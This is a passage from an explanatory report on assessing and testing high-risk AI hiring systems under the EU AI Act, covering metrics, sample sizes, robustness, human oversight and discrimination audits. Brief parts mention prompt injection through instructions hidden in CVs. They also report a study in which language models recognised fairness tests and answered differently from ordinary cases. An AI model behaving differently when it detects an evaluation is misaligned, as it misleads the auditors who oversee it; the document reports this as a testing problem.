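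| The provider starts marketing the scores as a way to select staff for redundancy | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |

The third case is the hardest. The definition refers to a change that affects compliance, without requiring that the change make the system worse. The provider has to repeat its tests to find out whether the new model has any effect, and this is much of the work of a new assessment. It is also unclear how precise a plan must be. A provider that writes "we may retrain the model at any time" has foreseen almost every update, and accepting such a plan would make the rule pointless. A reviewer could check a plan that names the data, the schedule and the permitted range of results.

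Under Annex VII, the notified body decides whether a change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A provider using internal control decides for itself whether a new assessment is needed, though an authority may later disagree. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

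### Should more systems need an outside assessment?

Seven of the eight areas in Annex III use internal control, so companies assess their own software for ranking job applicants or evaluating asylum claims, while a notified body may examine the AI in a gas boiler. Critics object that this leaves many of the uses that most affect fundamental rights without an outside check before sale. The people affected are also poorly placed to find faults themselves. A rejected applicant, for example, usually cannot tell whether the software made a mistake.

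The Commission defended this choice in its 2021 proposal for the Act. It argued that internal checks combined with strong enforcement after sale would be a reasonable solution, because the sector was innovative, regulation was at an early stage and expertise in auditing AI was still developing. Recital 125 of the Act adds that existing certifiers have experience in product safety, whereas these systems pose risks of a different kind. It therefore limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase".

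Later events have supported the argument about capacity. The high-risk duties were postponed partly because assessment arrangements were late, and requiring every hiring or education system to go through a notified body could have created a long queue. But limited capacity is a reason to introduce outside assessment gradually, and the argument weakens as notified bodies gain experience. The argument about different risks is less convincing, because biometric systems also threaten fundamental rights and the Act provides for notified bodies to assess them.

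Even for biometric systems, a provider can avoid the outside assessment by applying the standards in full. That makes sense if the standards specify what to measure and what result is good enough. If they let the provider set the threshold, nothing replaces the notified body's judgement.

Providers have some reasons to assess themselves honestly. Authorities can fine them, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that a CE marking does not protect a company from product liability. But EU product liability law mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it offers little to someone a system unfairly ranked last.

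An outside assessment would also have limits. Scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A hiring company that could choose its own notified body might look for a lenient one. Point 4.4 would require that body to run tests only if it found the company's tests inadequate.

Unless the Parliament or Council objects, the Commission can use Article 43(6) to extend all or part of Annex VII to the other seven areas without new legislation. For example, it could introduce periodic audits with additional tests for hiring software but leave the first assessment to the provider. This would address the complaint that internal control happens only once, and would need less capacity than full certification.

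Before using this power, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It can easily count notified bodies but will find it harder to get evidence on internal control. Providers' files are confidential, and a file that looks complete may rest on poor tests, so market surveillance authorities would need to inspect a sample of files and repeat some of the tests. The Commission must report on its use of the power by about 1 November 2028, only eleven months after the duties for Annex III systems begin.

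## How are accuracy, robustness and human oversight tested?

A provider, a notified body and an authority would all test the CV-screening system in much the same way. The tester defines the task and the population, collects test cases the developers have not used, chooses a metric, sets a threshold, runs the system and reports how uncertain the result is. According to the Commission's request for standards, "accuracy" in Article 15 means how well the system does its job, which is broader than the percentage of correct answers that engineers call accuracy.

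In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that value judgements are involved in choosing the metrics, balancing them against each other, deciding how to measure them, and setting the threshold. Each choice affects who is harmed by the system's mistakes. A tester who accepts a software package's default settings also makes these choices, perhaps without noticing.

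### Collecting the test cases

The tester first writes down what the system should do and for whom. For example, a hiring system might be meant to find the qualified applicants for nursing, warehouse and office jobs in Poland and Spain. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with an Italian bank on a list of 488 questions for developers of hiring software (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The questions on test data include which languages and file formats the system supports, whether the test CVs resemble those it will process in use, and how the developers chose the correct answers.

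Finding correct answers to test the system against is often the hardest part. The company could use past hiring decisions, but these repeat the mistakes of the recruiters who made them and do not show how rejected applicants would have done in the job. It could instead ask experienced recruiters to judge each CV without seeing the system's score. But if two recruiters disagree about 15 CVs in 100, a miss rate of 4% means little until the company decides whose judgement counts as correct.

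Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by creating the CVs. They collected 186 job advertisements and had language models write CVs that met exactly the stated requirements. They made versions with one, two or three qualifications added or removed, so they knew which CV in each pair was better. They gave the pairs to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, which could pick a candidate or decline to choose.

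When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the models picked the better one in 73% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model and on which system had written the CVs. When they differed by one, the range was 44% to 93%. For most models, the great majority of errors were refusals to choose, which a recruiter can correct more easily than a wrong choice. Newer models may do better. The method works only if one candidate has all the other's qualifications and at least one more, but recruiters often have to weigh differences such as longer experience against a better degree.

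The test cases must also be new to the system. A model can partly memorise its training data, so a high score on CVs it was trained on is poor evidence of how it will treat new applicants. If one person applied for three jobs, all three applications should go in either the training data or the test data, not be divided between them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a similar problem in skin cancer detection, where several photographs may come from one patient.

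A test set can also become less reliable when developers reuse it. If they try each new version on the same 1,000 CVs and keep the changes that raise the score, they gradually fit the system to those CVs. A provider that builds on another company's language model usually cannot see the training data, so if a test CV has been published online, the provider cannot rule out that the model was trained on it. Castleman and colleagues used current job advertisements and newly written CVs for this reason.

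Finally, the test cases must represent the people employers will use the system on. A common method is stratified sampling, in which the tester fixes the share of each type of case in advance. This becomes difficult when there are several characteristics to cover. Four languages, six occupations and three levels of experience make 72 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 CVs would contain an average of about 14 for each. The tester has to either collect far more CVs or decide which combinations matter most and risk missing the system's faults in the others.

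### Choosing a metric

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 applicants were qualified, and the system shortlisted 100 people, of whom 70 were qualified. Suppose it shortlisted everyone who scored above a cut-off of 70 points. With a cut-off of 55, it would shortlist 230 people, of whom 92 are qualified.

| Metric | Definition | Cut-off 70 | Cut-off 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all applicants classified correctly | 94% | 85% |
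| False negative rate, or miss rate | Share of qualified applicants left out | 30% | 8% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 3% | 15% |
| Precision | Share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 70% | 40% |

If the company requires 90% accuracy or 60% precision, the same model passes with the higher cut-off and fails with the lower one. If it requires a miss rate below 10%, the model passes only with the lower cut-off. Low precision burdens the employer, because its recruiters have to read more unsuitable CVs, while a high miss rate harms qualified applicants.

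The tester can combine the two kinds of error by giving each a weight and adding them up. If a missed applicant counts as much as four unsuitable CVs on the shortlist, the higher cut-off is better, with a weighted total of 150 against 170. If a missed applicant counts as much as six, the lower cut-off is better, with 186 against 210. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that in skin cancer detection, such a weight implies that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of the health service, which is ethically controversial.

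Some popular metrics contain a weighting that is harder to see. The F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of qualified applicants the system finds. With a cut-off of 55, the system has an F1 score of 0.56. Another system with 92% precision that finds only 40% of qualified applicants has the same score, although it misses 60 qualified applicants instead of 8. Reporting precision and recall separately shows employers and authorities this difference.

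Precision also depends on the share of applicants who are qualified. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants were qualified and the two error rates stayed the same, precision with the lower cut-off would fall from 40% to about 11%. An employer therefore cannot rely on a precision figure in the instructions for use unless its own applicants include a similar share of qualified people.

A further metric, calibration, matters if the system presents its scores as probabilities. The system is well calibrated if about 80% of the applicants to whom it gives an 80% chance of being qualified are qualified. If the true figure is 60%, the scores are too high. A system can rank applicants perfectly and still be badly calibrated, since halving every score would leave the order unchanged. Halving the scores would affect an employer that interviews everybody with a score above 80%, but not one that interviews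 the top 20.

### Setting the threshold

The company must then decide how good the results have to be before it sees any. It could compare the system with the recruiters who do the job now, but it would have to choose between the average recruiter and the best one. The standard also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a skin cancer detector that replaces check-ups by dermatologists should outperform dermatologists, while a lower standard may be enough for one that only supports general practitioners.

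The same reasoning applies to hiring. A company should set a stricter limit on the miss rate if its recruiters read only the shortlist, because a qualified applicant with a low score then has no chance. If recruiters read every CV and the system only suggests the order, that applicant could still be chosen. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy (covered in a later section) to leave decisions about such limits largely to providers.

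The company should also decide in advance whether the measured rate has to meet the threshold or the test has to show that the true rate does, which is much harder. The Act refers to "probabilistic thresholds" without specifying which is required.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the company promises that its system misses fewer than 5% of qualified applicants. It tests the system on 500 qualified applicants, and the system misses 20. The measured miss rate is 4%, but another 500 applicants would probably have given a slightly different figure. The tester can allow for this with a confidence bound. A common choice for rates is the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound:

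upper bound = [p + z²/(2n) + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.645. If the tester accepts only systems whose upper bound is below 5%, a system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% will pass about one time in 20.

| Qualified applicants tested | Missed | Measured miss rate | Upper bound | Does the test support "below 5%"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
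| 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.7% | No |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% | 4.8% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% | 4.8% | Yes |

The test behind the first result was too small to show whether the promise is true. At a measured rate of 4%, the company would need about 1,300 qualified applicants to bring the upper bound just below 5%. If one applicant in ten is qualified, it would have to collect about 13,000 applications and have people judge all of them.

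Good systems also often fail small tests. A system with a true miss rate of 4% would pass a test on 500 qualified applicants only about one time in five, and a test on 2,000 about two times in three. A provider that knows this may prefer to report only the measured rate, so readers should always check the number of cases.

In the earlier example, the system shortlisted 81% of qualified applicants and the threshold was 80%. By the same method, the company would need to test the system on about 4,330 qualified applicants to show that the true figure is above 80%. If the system had shortlisted 85%, about 175 would have been enough, because a result further from the threshold can be confirmed with a smaller test.

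A simpler rule works for rare failures: if a system has no failures in 300 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is about three divided by the number of trials, so a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without any. Ten versions of each of 30 CVs make 300 trials, but these are not independent, because a system that handles one version of a CV well will probably handle the other nine well too.

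A passed test is weaker evidence if the company has made several attempts. Suppose it tests six versions of the system, each on new applicants, and every version has a true miss rate of exactly 5%. The chance that at least one passes is about 26%. An authority can take this into account only if the company has kept the reports of the failed tests.

A confidence bound accounts only for random sampling error. If the test contains too few Polish CVs, or recruiters labelled good applicants as unqualified, a larger sample with the same flaws will make the estimate more precise but will not correct it.

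### Testing robustness

The tests so far measure how the system performs on ordinary cases. Robustness tests examine what happens when something changes or goes wrong. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods, including stress testing with extreme inputs, deliberately introducing faults into the system's components, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would.

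#### Changed inputs

The simplest method is to change something that should not affect the scores and count how many scores change, as with the 300 CVs in a new layout. The tester does not need to know the correct scores, but must decide which changes should be harmless. The test covers only the changes the tester thought of. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which used 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common, reports that language models favour text in their own style. A tester who varied only fonts and layouts would miss this. A system can also pass the test with poor scores, for example by giving every applicant 50 points.

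#### Shifted populations

The tester can also run the system on people unlike those in the original test. When Castleman and colleagues replaced their constructed CVs with anonymised real ones from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. For software engineering jobs, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 94% to 87%, and Meta's older Llama 3.3 fell from 72% to 43%. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both sets, so the constructed CVs were a better guide to which model to buy than to how often it would be right. A test like this provides evidence only about the new population it uses. It cannot predict how applicants will change after the system is sold, so the system also needs monitoring.

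#### Missing data

To test how the system handles incomplete CVs, the tester can delete dates, remove the education section or leave out the second page of a scan. The company has to decide beforehand how the system should respond. For a missing page, it should probably warn the recruiter, because a low score would look like a judgement about the applicant. Deleting information at random may make the system look better than it is, because real gaps are not random. Refugees, for example, may be less able to document their training than other applicants.

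#### Repeated runs

Many systems built on language models can give different answers to the same input. The tester can measure this variation by scoring each CV 20 times and counting the applicants who score above the cut-off in some runs and below it in others.

Suppose one system always rejects the same 4% of qualified applicants, while another has a 4% chance of rejecting each qualified applicant on any given run. A test with one run per CV would find that both systems reject about 4% of qualified applicants. But the first system would reject the same people each time they applied for a similar job, while the second would rarely reject the same person twice. Testers can detect this difference by running each CV several times. These repeated runs do not replace additional applicants, because ten runs on each of 50 CVs are not 500 independent cases.

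The company that supplies the underlying model may also update it, which Punzi and colleagues list as a possible cause of inconsistent scores. The provider can rerun a fixed set of CVs after every update to check whether the scores have changed, but it still has to find out whether the new scores are better or worse.

#### Security

In a security test, testers try to manipulate the system, for example with instructions hidden in a CV, or to make it disclose other applicants' data. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the result depends on the testers' skill, time and access. The rule about 300 trials does not apply here either, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random and can reuse and share any that work. A useful report therefore describes what the testers tried and for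 how long, and the provider repeats the test as new attacks become known.

### Testing human oversight

The methods above test the software on its own, but human oversight under Article 14 depends on what people do with it. A recruiter with automation bias, for example, might see a strong CV with a score of 35 and assume the CV has a flaw they missed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

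People can also reject good advice from an AI system. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found this more common than over-reliance, although the pattern depended on the context. Tests of human oversight therefore have to check for both.

Checklists for human oversight often don't test whether people correct the system's mistakes. Buscemi and colleagues list seven ways of checking oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take control and that the system keeps logs. They classify all seven as controls, which check procedures and safeguards, rather than as tests of behaviour. A company that uses AI to score job applicants could pass all seven even if its recruiters never corrected a wrong score.

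#### People alone, the system alone, and both together

To measure whether oversight works, an experimenter can compare three conditions on the same cases: people without the system, the system without people, and people using the system. Suppose recruiters find 80% of qualified applicants on their own, the system finds 90%, and recruiters using the system find 86%. Comparing only the recruiters' results with and without the system would show that it helped them, but not that their involvement lowered the share found from 90% to 86%.

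This pattern is common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. AI agents carried out nearly all of this review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. However, their conventional 2024 review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern. The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product.

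The effect of human review depends largely on whether the people or the AI are better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the 2024 review found a gain of 0.46 from combining people and AI when the people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. As systems improve, human review may therefore lower average performance more often.

Article 14 aims to prevent or reduce risks, which is a reason not to judge oversight by average performance alone. An overseer who stops a few serious mistakes but spoils some good decisions may be worth having even if the average falls. Experimenters should therefore report separately what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's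 two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but produced no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong.

#### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with professionals in 2023, in a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues titled *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so, while the "fair" models used neither detail.

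Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. 460 of them decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with advice which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

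The professionals followed advice from the fair and the generic model equally often. Even when the model's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and against Italians. The advice had a small influence on each choice, which produced a clear pattern over thousands of choices.

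The professionals overrode the fair model in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The experiment had no group in which the system decided alone. Instead, Gaudeul and colleagues calculated that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whether it was fair or generic. They note that they may have overestimated how well the models would work on new people, because they did not keep a separate test set. The experiment also used adding up numbers as a crude substitute for a job. The results are good evidence that a warning and the power to override do not prevent discrimination by themselves, but weaker evidence of how often recruiters would follow current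 hiring software.

#### Why other experiments found something different

People followed biased advice much more closely in another hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice. Participants chose three of five candidates in each of four rounds, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Four of the five candidates were equally qualified and differed in race. Without advice, participants chose the racial groups at equal rates, but with biased advice they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). Wilson told the University of Washington (2025) that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious.

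The difference may be due to the task. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose from four equally qualified candidates, so they had no reason based on qualifications to reject the advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had stated their own preferences beforehand, and they chose between applicants who differed in education, income and interview score.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found more favourable results in real recruitment. It analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters search a CV database and contact suitable people. For each job, the recruiters could look at a list of candidates recommended by AI or skip it. The study divided a woman's chance of being selected by a man's, so 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when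 they looked at it first.

Here recruiters did correct the system, but mostly by searching for candidates themselves rather than by reviewing its list. Among the candidates they contacted from the list, the ratio was 0.79, better than the AI alone but slightly below the recruiters' own searches. The highest ratio, 0.88, came from searches they made after looking at the list. This suggests that overseers may do more good when they can look for candidates themselves than when they can only accept or reject suggestions. However, the recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. The study also did not measure whether the candidates were the best for the job.

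#### What this means for a provider's own test

Because these results differ so much, the provider of the CV-screening system cannot assume that recruiters will rely on it too much or too little, and has to test it with the people who will use it. In the trial suggested earlier, recruiters receive 40 rankings, 10 of them with deliberate errors. The provider should count the errors they correct and the correct rankings they wrongly change, and set a threshold for each in advance. A second group should work without the system. If 30 recruiters use the system, they make 300 decisions on wrong rankings, but the uncertainty is greater than for 300 independent cases because each recruiter makes 10 of the decisions.

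The recruiters should use the real interface under realistic time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A trial with one-click corrections would therefore be misleading if the finished product requires a written justification for each one. Ten errors in 40 rankings is also probably far more than recruiters would see at work, and people who keep finding errors are likely to look harder for the next one. The provider could instead hide a few errors among several hundred rankings over some weeks, but it would then need many more recruiters to measure how often they notice the errors.

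## How is discrimination tested?

The CV-screening system could pass all the tests described so far and still treat some groups of applicants worse than others. Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires it to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Both points concern the data, but a provider can seldom tell from the data alone whether a bias affects the scores, so it usually has to run the system as well.

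Four EU directives define direct and indirect discrimination in almost the same way, according to *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025). Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A system that deducts points for foreign-sounding names discriminates directly, while one that deducts points for career breaks may discriminate indirectly against women.

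### Comparing outcomes between groups

The first method looks for differences in how the system treats whole groups:

1. The tester chooses the groups, the decision to examine and the measure before seeing any results.
2. The tester runs the system on applicants whose group is known and records whom it shortlists.
3. The tester calculates the measure for each group, with its uncertainty.
4. If the groups differ, the tester looks for the cause, for example by removing one criterion at a time and running the system again.

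Three measures are common:

| Measure | Definition | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Share of one group that the system selects, divided by the share of the comparison group | Each applicant's group and result |
| Difference in error rates | For example, the miss rate in one group minus the miss rate in the other | Also who is really qualified |
| Calibration by group | Whether applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified in each group | Also each applicant's score |

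These measures generally cannot all be equal across groups with different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, but only 20 of 100 in group B. The system finds 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and wrongly shortlists 10% of the unqualified ones, so its error rates are equal. It shortlists 45 people from group A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 24 from group B, of whom 16 are qualified. The selection-rate ratio is therefore 0.53. Shortlisted applicants are also more likely to be qualified in group A (89%) than in group B (67%).

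The conflict follows from the definitions. If p is the base rate, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless precision is perfect. To raise precision in group B to 89% without missing more qualified applicants, the provider would have to cut that group's false positive rate from 10% to 2.5%. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to reach the shortlist as one from group B.

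Equal selection rates also have a drawback. If the system shortlisted 35 people from each group, it would miss at least 15 qualified applicants in group A and shortlist at least 15 unqualified ones in group B. A system that made no mistakes would still select 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

A provider therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most for the system's use. For hiring, there is a good case for equal miss rates, because a qualified applicant should have the same chance whatever their group. But measuring miss rates requires knowing who is qualified. If the recruiters who judged the test CVs underrated group B, they will have labelled some of its qualified applicants as unqualified, and the miss rates can look equal even if the system has reproduced the recruiters' prejudice. The selection-rate ratio avoids this problem because it does not use qualifications, but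 this also means it cannot show whether a difference is justified.

### A worked example

Suppose the system selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 44 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.73. At group A's rate, the system would have selected 60 applicants from group B instead of 44.

The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval using the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of √(1/44 − 1/200 + 1/300 − 1/1,000), or about 0.14. The resulting interval for the ratio is about 0.56 to 0.97. It excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The interval does not identify the cause, which could be a biased model, a difference in qualifications or a job requirement that fewer people in group B meet.

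The interval also includes 0.8, the threshold in the United States' four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The measured ratio fails the rule, but the sample is too small to show whether the true ratio does. The result is compatible with a true ratio of 0.9, which would pass, and with one of 0.6, which would fail badly. With the same selection rates, the tester would need about ten times as many applicants in each group to bring the whole interval below 0.8.

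Even in the United States, the threshold is less firm than its frequent use in computer science suggests. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that the federal agency for equal employment opportunity has called it "merely a rule of thumb". EU law has no equivalent. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to a "standard" than to a "rule", because the outcome depends on whether the employer can justify the practice. A ratio of 0.73 might be lawful if it results from a language requirement that nurses need to treat patients safely, while a ratio of 0.9 might be unlawful if the requirement behind it has nothing to do with the job.

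According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a court may find a system discriminatory even if it satisfies a particular fairness metric. Article 9 requires providers to set thresholds in advance, and it would be sensible to set one for discrimination, but meeting that threshold does not make the system lawful. A fixed legal threshold would be more predictable, but providers could then adjust their systems to just pass it and stop looking for the cause of any disparity.

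Uncertainty grows quickly when the tester looks at people who belong to several groups at once. Suppose 20 of the 200 applicants in group B are women over 50, and the system selects three of them. Their ratio compared with group A is 0.5, but the interval runs from roughly 0.18 to 1.43. If the system had selected three more, the ratio would have been 1. Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. In 20 independent comparisons without any real difference, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is about 64%. But a tester who leaves out small groups may miss discrimination that affects, say, older women from a minority but neither older applicants nor women in general. To get larger samples, the tester can combine data from several employers or invent as many applicants as the test requires.

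### Submitting paired applications

The second method tests whether a particular trait changes the result for an otherwise identical applicant. Economists developed it to study human recruiters, by answering job advertisements with fictitious applications. To use it on software:

1. The tester takes a CV and makes a copy that differs only in a protected trait or a proxy for one. A proxy is a detail associated with the trait, such as a name or membership of a women's football club.
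2. The tester submits the two versions separately, so that the system cannot compare them.
3. The tester counts the pairs in which only one version succeeds, and which version it was.
4. The tester repeats this with control pairs, such as two names from the same group, to find out how often an irrelevant change alters the result.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The models read one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. These are the results for four of them:

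| Model | Released | Pairs in which only the White name got a "yes" | Pairs in which only the Black name got a "yes" | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.1 in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 0.1 in favour of Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.6 in favour of Black names |

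Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether a gap could be due to chance. The test ignores pairs with the same answer for both candidates. If b and c are the two counts in the table, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The statistic is about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini.

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after a correction for the number of models tested), and four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models with human values caused the reversal, but they did not test this explanation. A provider that builds on another company's model therefore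 cannot assume that the model will still favour the same group after an update.

With GPT-5.4-mini, the two candidates received different answers in 7% of pairs, more than with GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences almost cancelled out in the average. Some candidates may have lost an interview because of their name even though neither group lost overall. Control pairs, in which both names come from the same group, would show whether the answer changes just as often. If it does, the problem is inconsistency and not race.

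Paired tests can also detect discrimination that a comparison of selection rates would miss. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91% of candidates, so its gap of 2.1 points corresponds to a selection-rate ratio of about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. Yet only the names differed, which points to direct discrimination.

The names and advertisements were American, so the results are only a rough guide for Europe. A provider that sells in Poland and Spain would need to test with names and other details that recruiters there associate with local minorities.

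### How the design affects the result

The way a tester asks the question can affect the result as much as the applicant's background does. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

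However, the models usually recognised the more obvious tests. When they ranked four copies of the same application under different names, they always declared a tie, and when asked an open question afterwards, they described such requests as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also declared a tie when the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby. A tie on identical applications is therefore poor evidence that a system treats real applicants equally. Vohra and Ravikiran instead hid the comparison among applications of different quality, and the models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

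In these disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any that Vohra and Ravikiran found for race. A tester who always listed the White candidate first could mistake this for racial bias. To check that their method could detect discrimination, the researchers also planted disparities of known size in the data. The method reliably recovered large disparities but not the smallest ones, so the results do not rule out small effects.

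Forcing a model to choose between two equally qualified candidates can create an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine smaller open-weight models on 620 versions of Australian CVs. When the models had to pick one candidate from each pair, the selection-rate ratio for minority applicants appeared to be 0.39. But the models mostly chose whichever CV came first, and tended to prefer CVs with an extra section. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

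The result also depends on which output the tester examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 CVs in 12 versions each, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. The models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8% on average, but recommended only slightly more managerial jobs for them. A provider that tested only the job recommendations might have missed most of the problem.

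Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", a difference often found in real CVs and references. In a separate test on 300 CVs, where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Including such wording makes a test more realistic, but a provider could argue that "decisive" is relevant to the job. Changing one detail at a time avoids that dispute but may miss the combined effect.

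Different signals of the same group can lead to different conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study with 14.8 million prompts in which the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the signal. A careful tester therefore uses several signals, formats and outputs, and reports all the results.

These tests are still needed when names are removed from CVs. Chen and Xiao's models inferred candidates' ethnic background from descriptions of community work and interests, even though every CV listed the same language. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, and succeeded in 9% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, when the clues were faint. The inferred ethnicity hardly affected the candidates' scores, so a system that can infer ethnicity does not necessarily use it. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) notes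 that grammatical gender in German can reveal further information.

### Using sensitive data under Article 4a

Paired tests can use invented applicants, but testers who compare outcomes for real groups need to know who belongs to each one. CVs seldom state ethnicity, religion or disability, and many firms have never collected this information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats it as a special category of personal data and generally prohibits its use. Gender and age are not special categories, so providers can test for differences between men and women or between age groups under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

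Article 4a provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The Digital Omnibus moved it there from Article 10(5), and it already applies, so that providers can prepare for the high-risk duties. The provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions as well as the GDPR's own requirements:

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What it could mean for the CV-screening company |
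|---|---|
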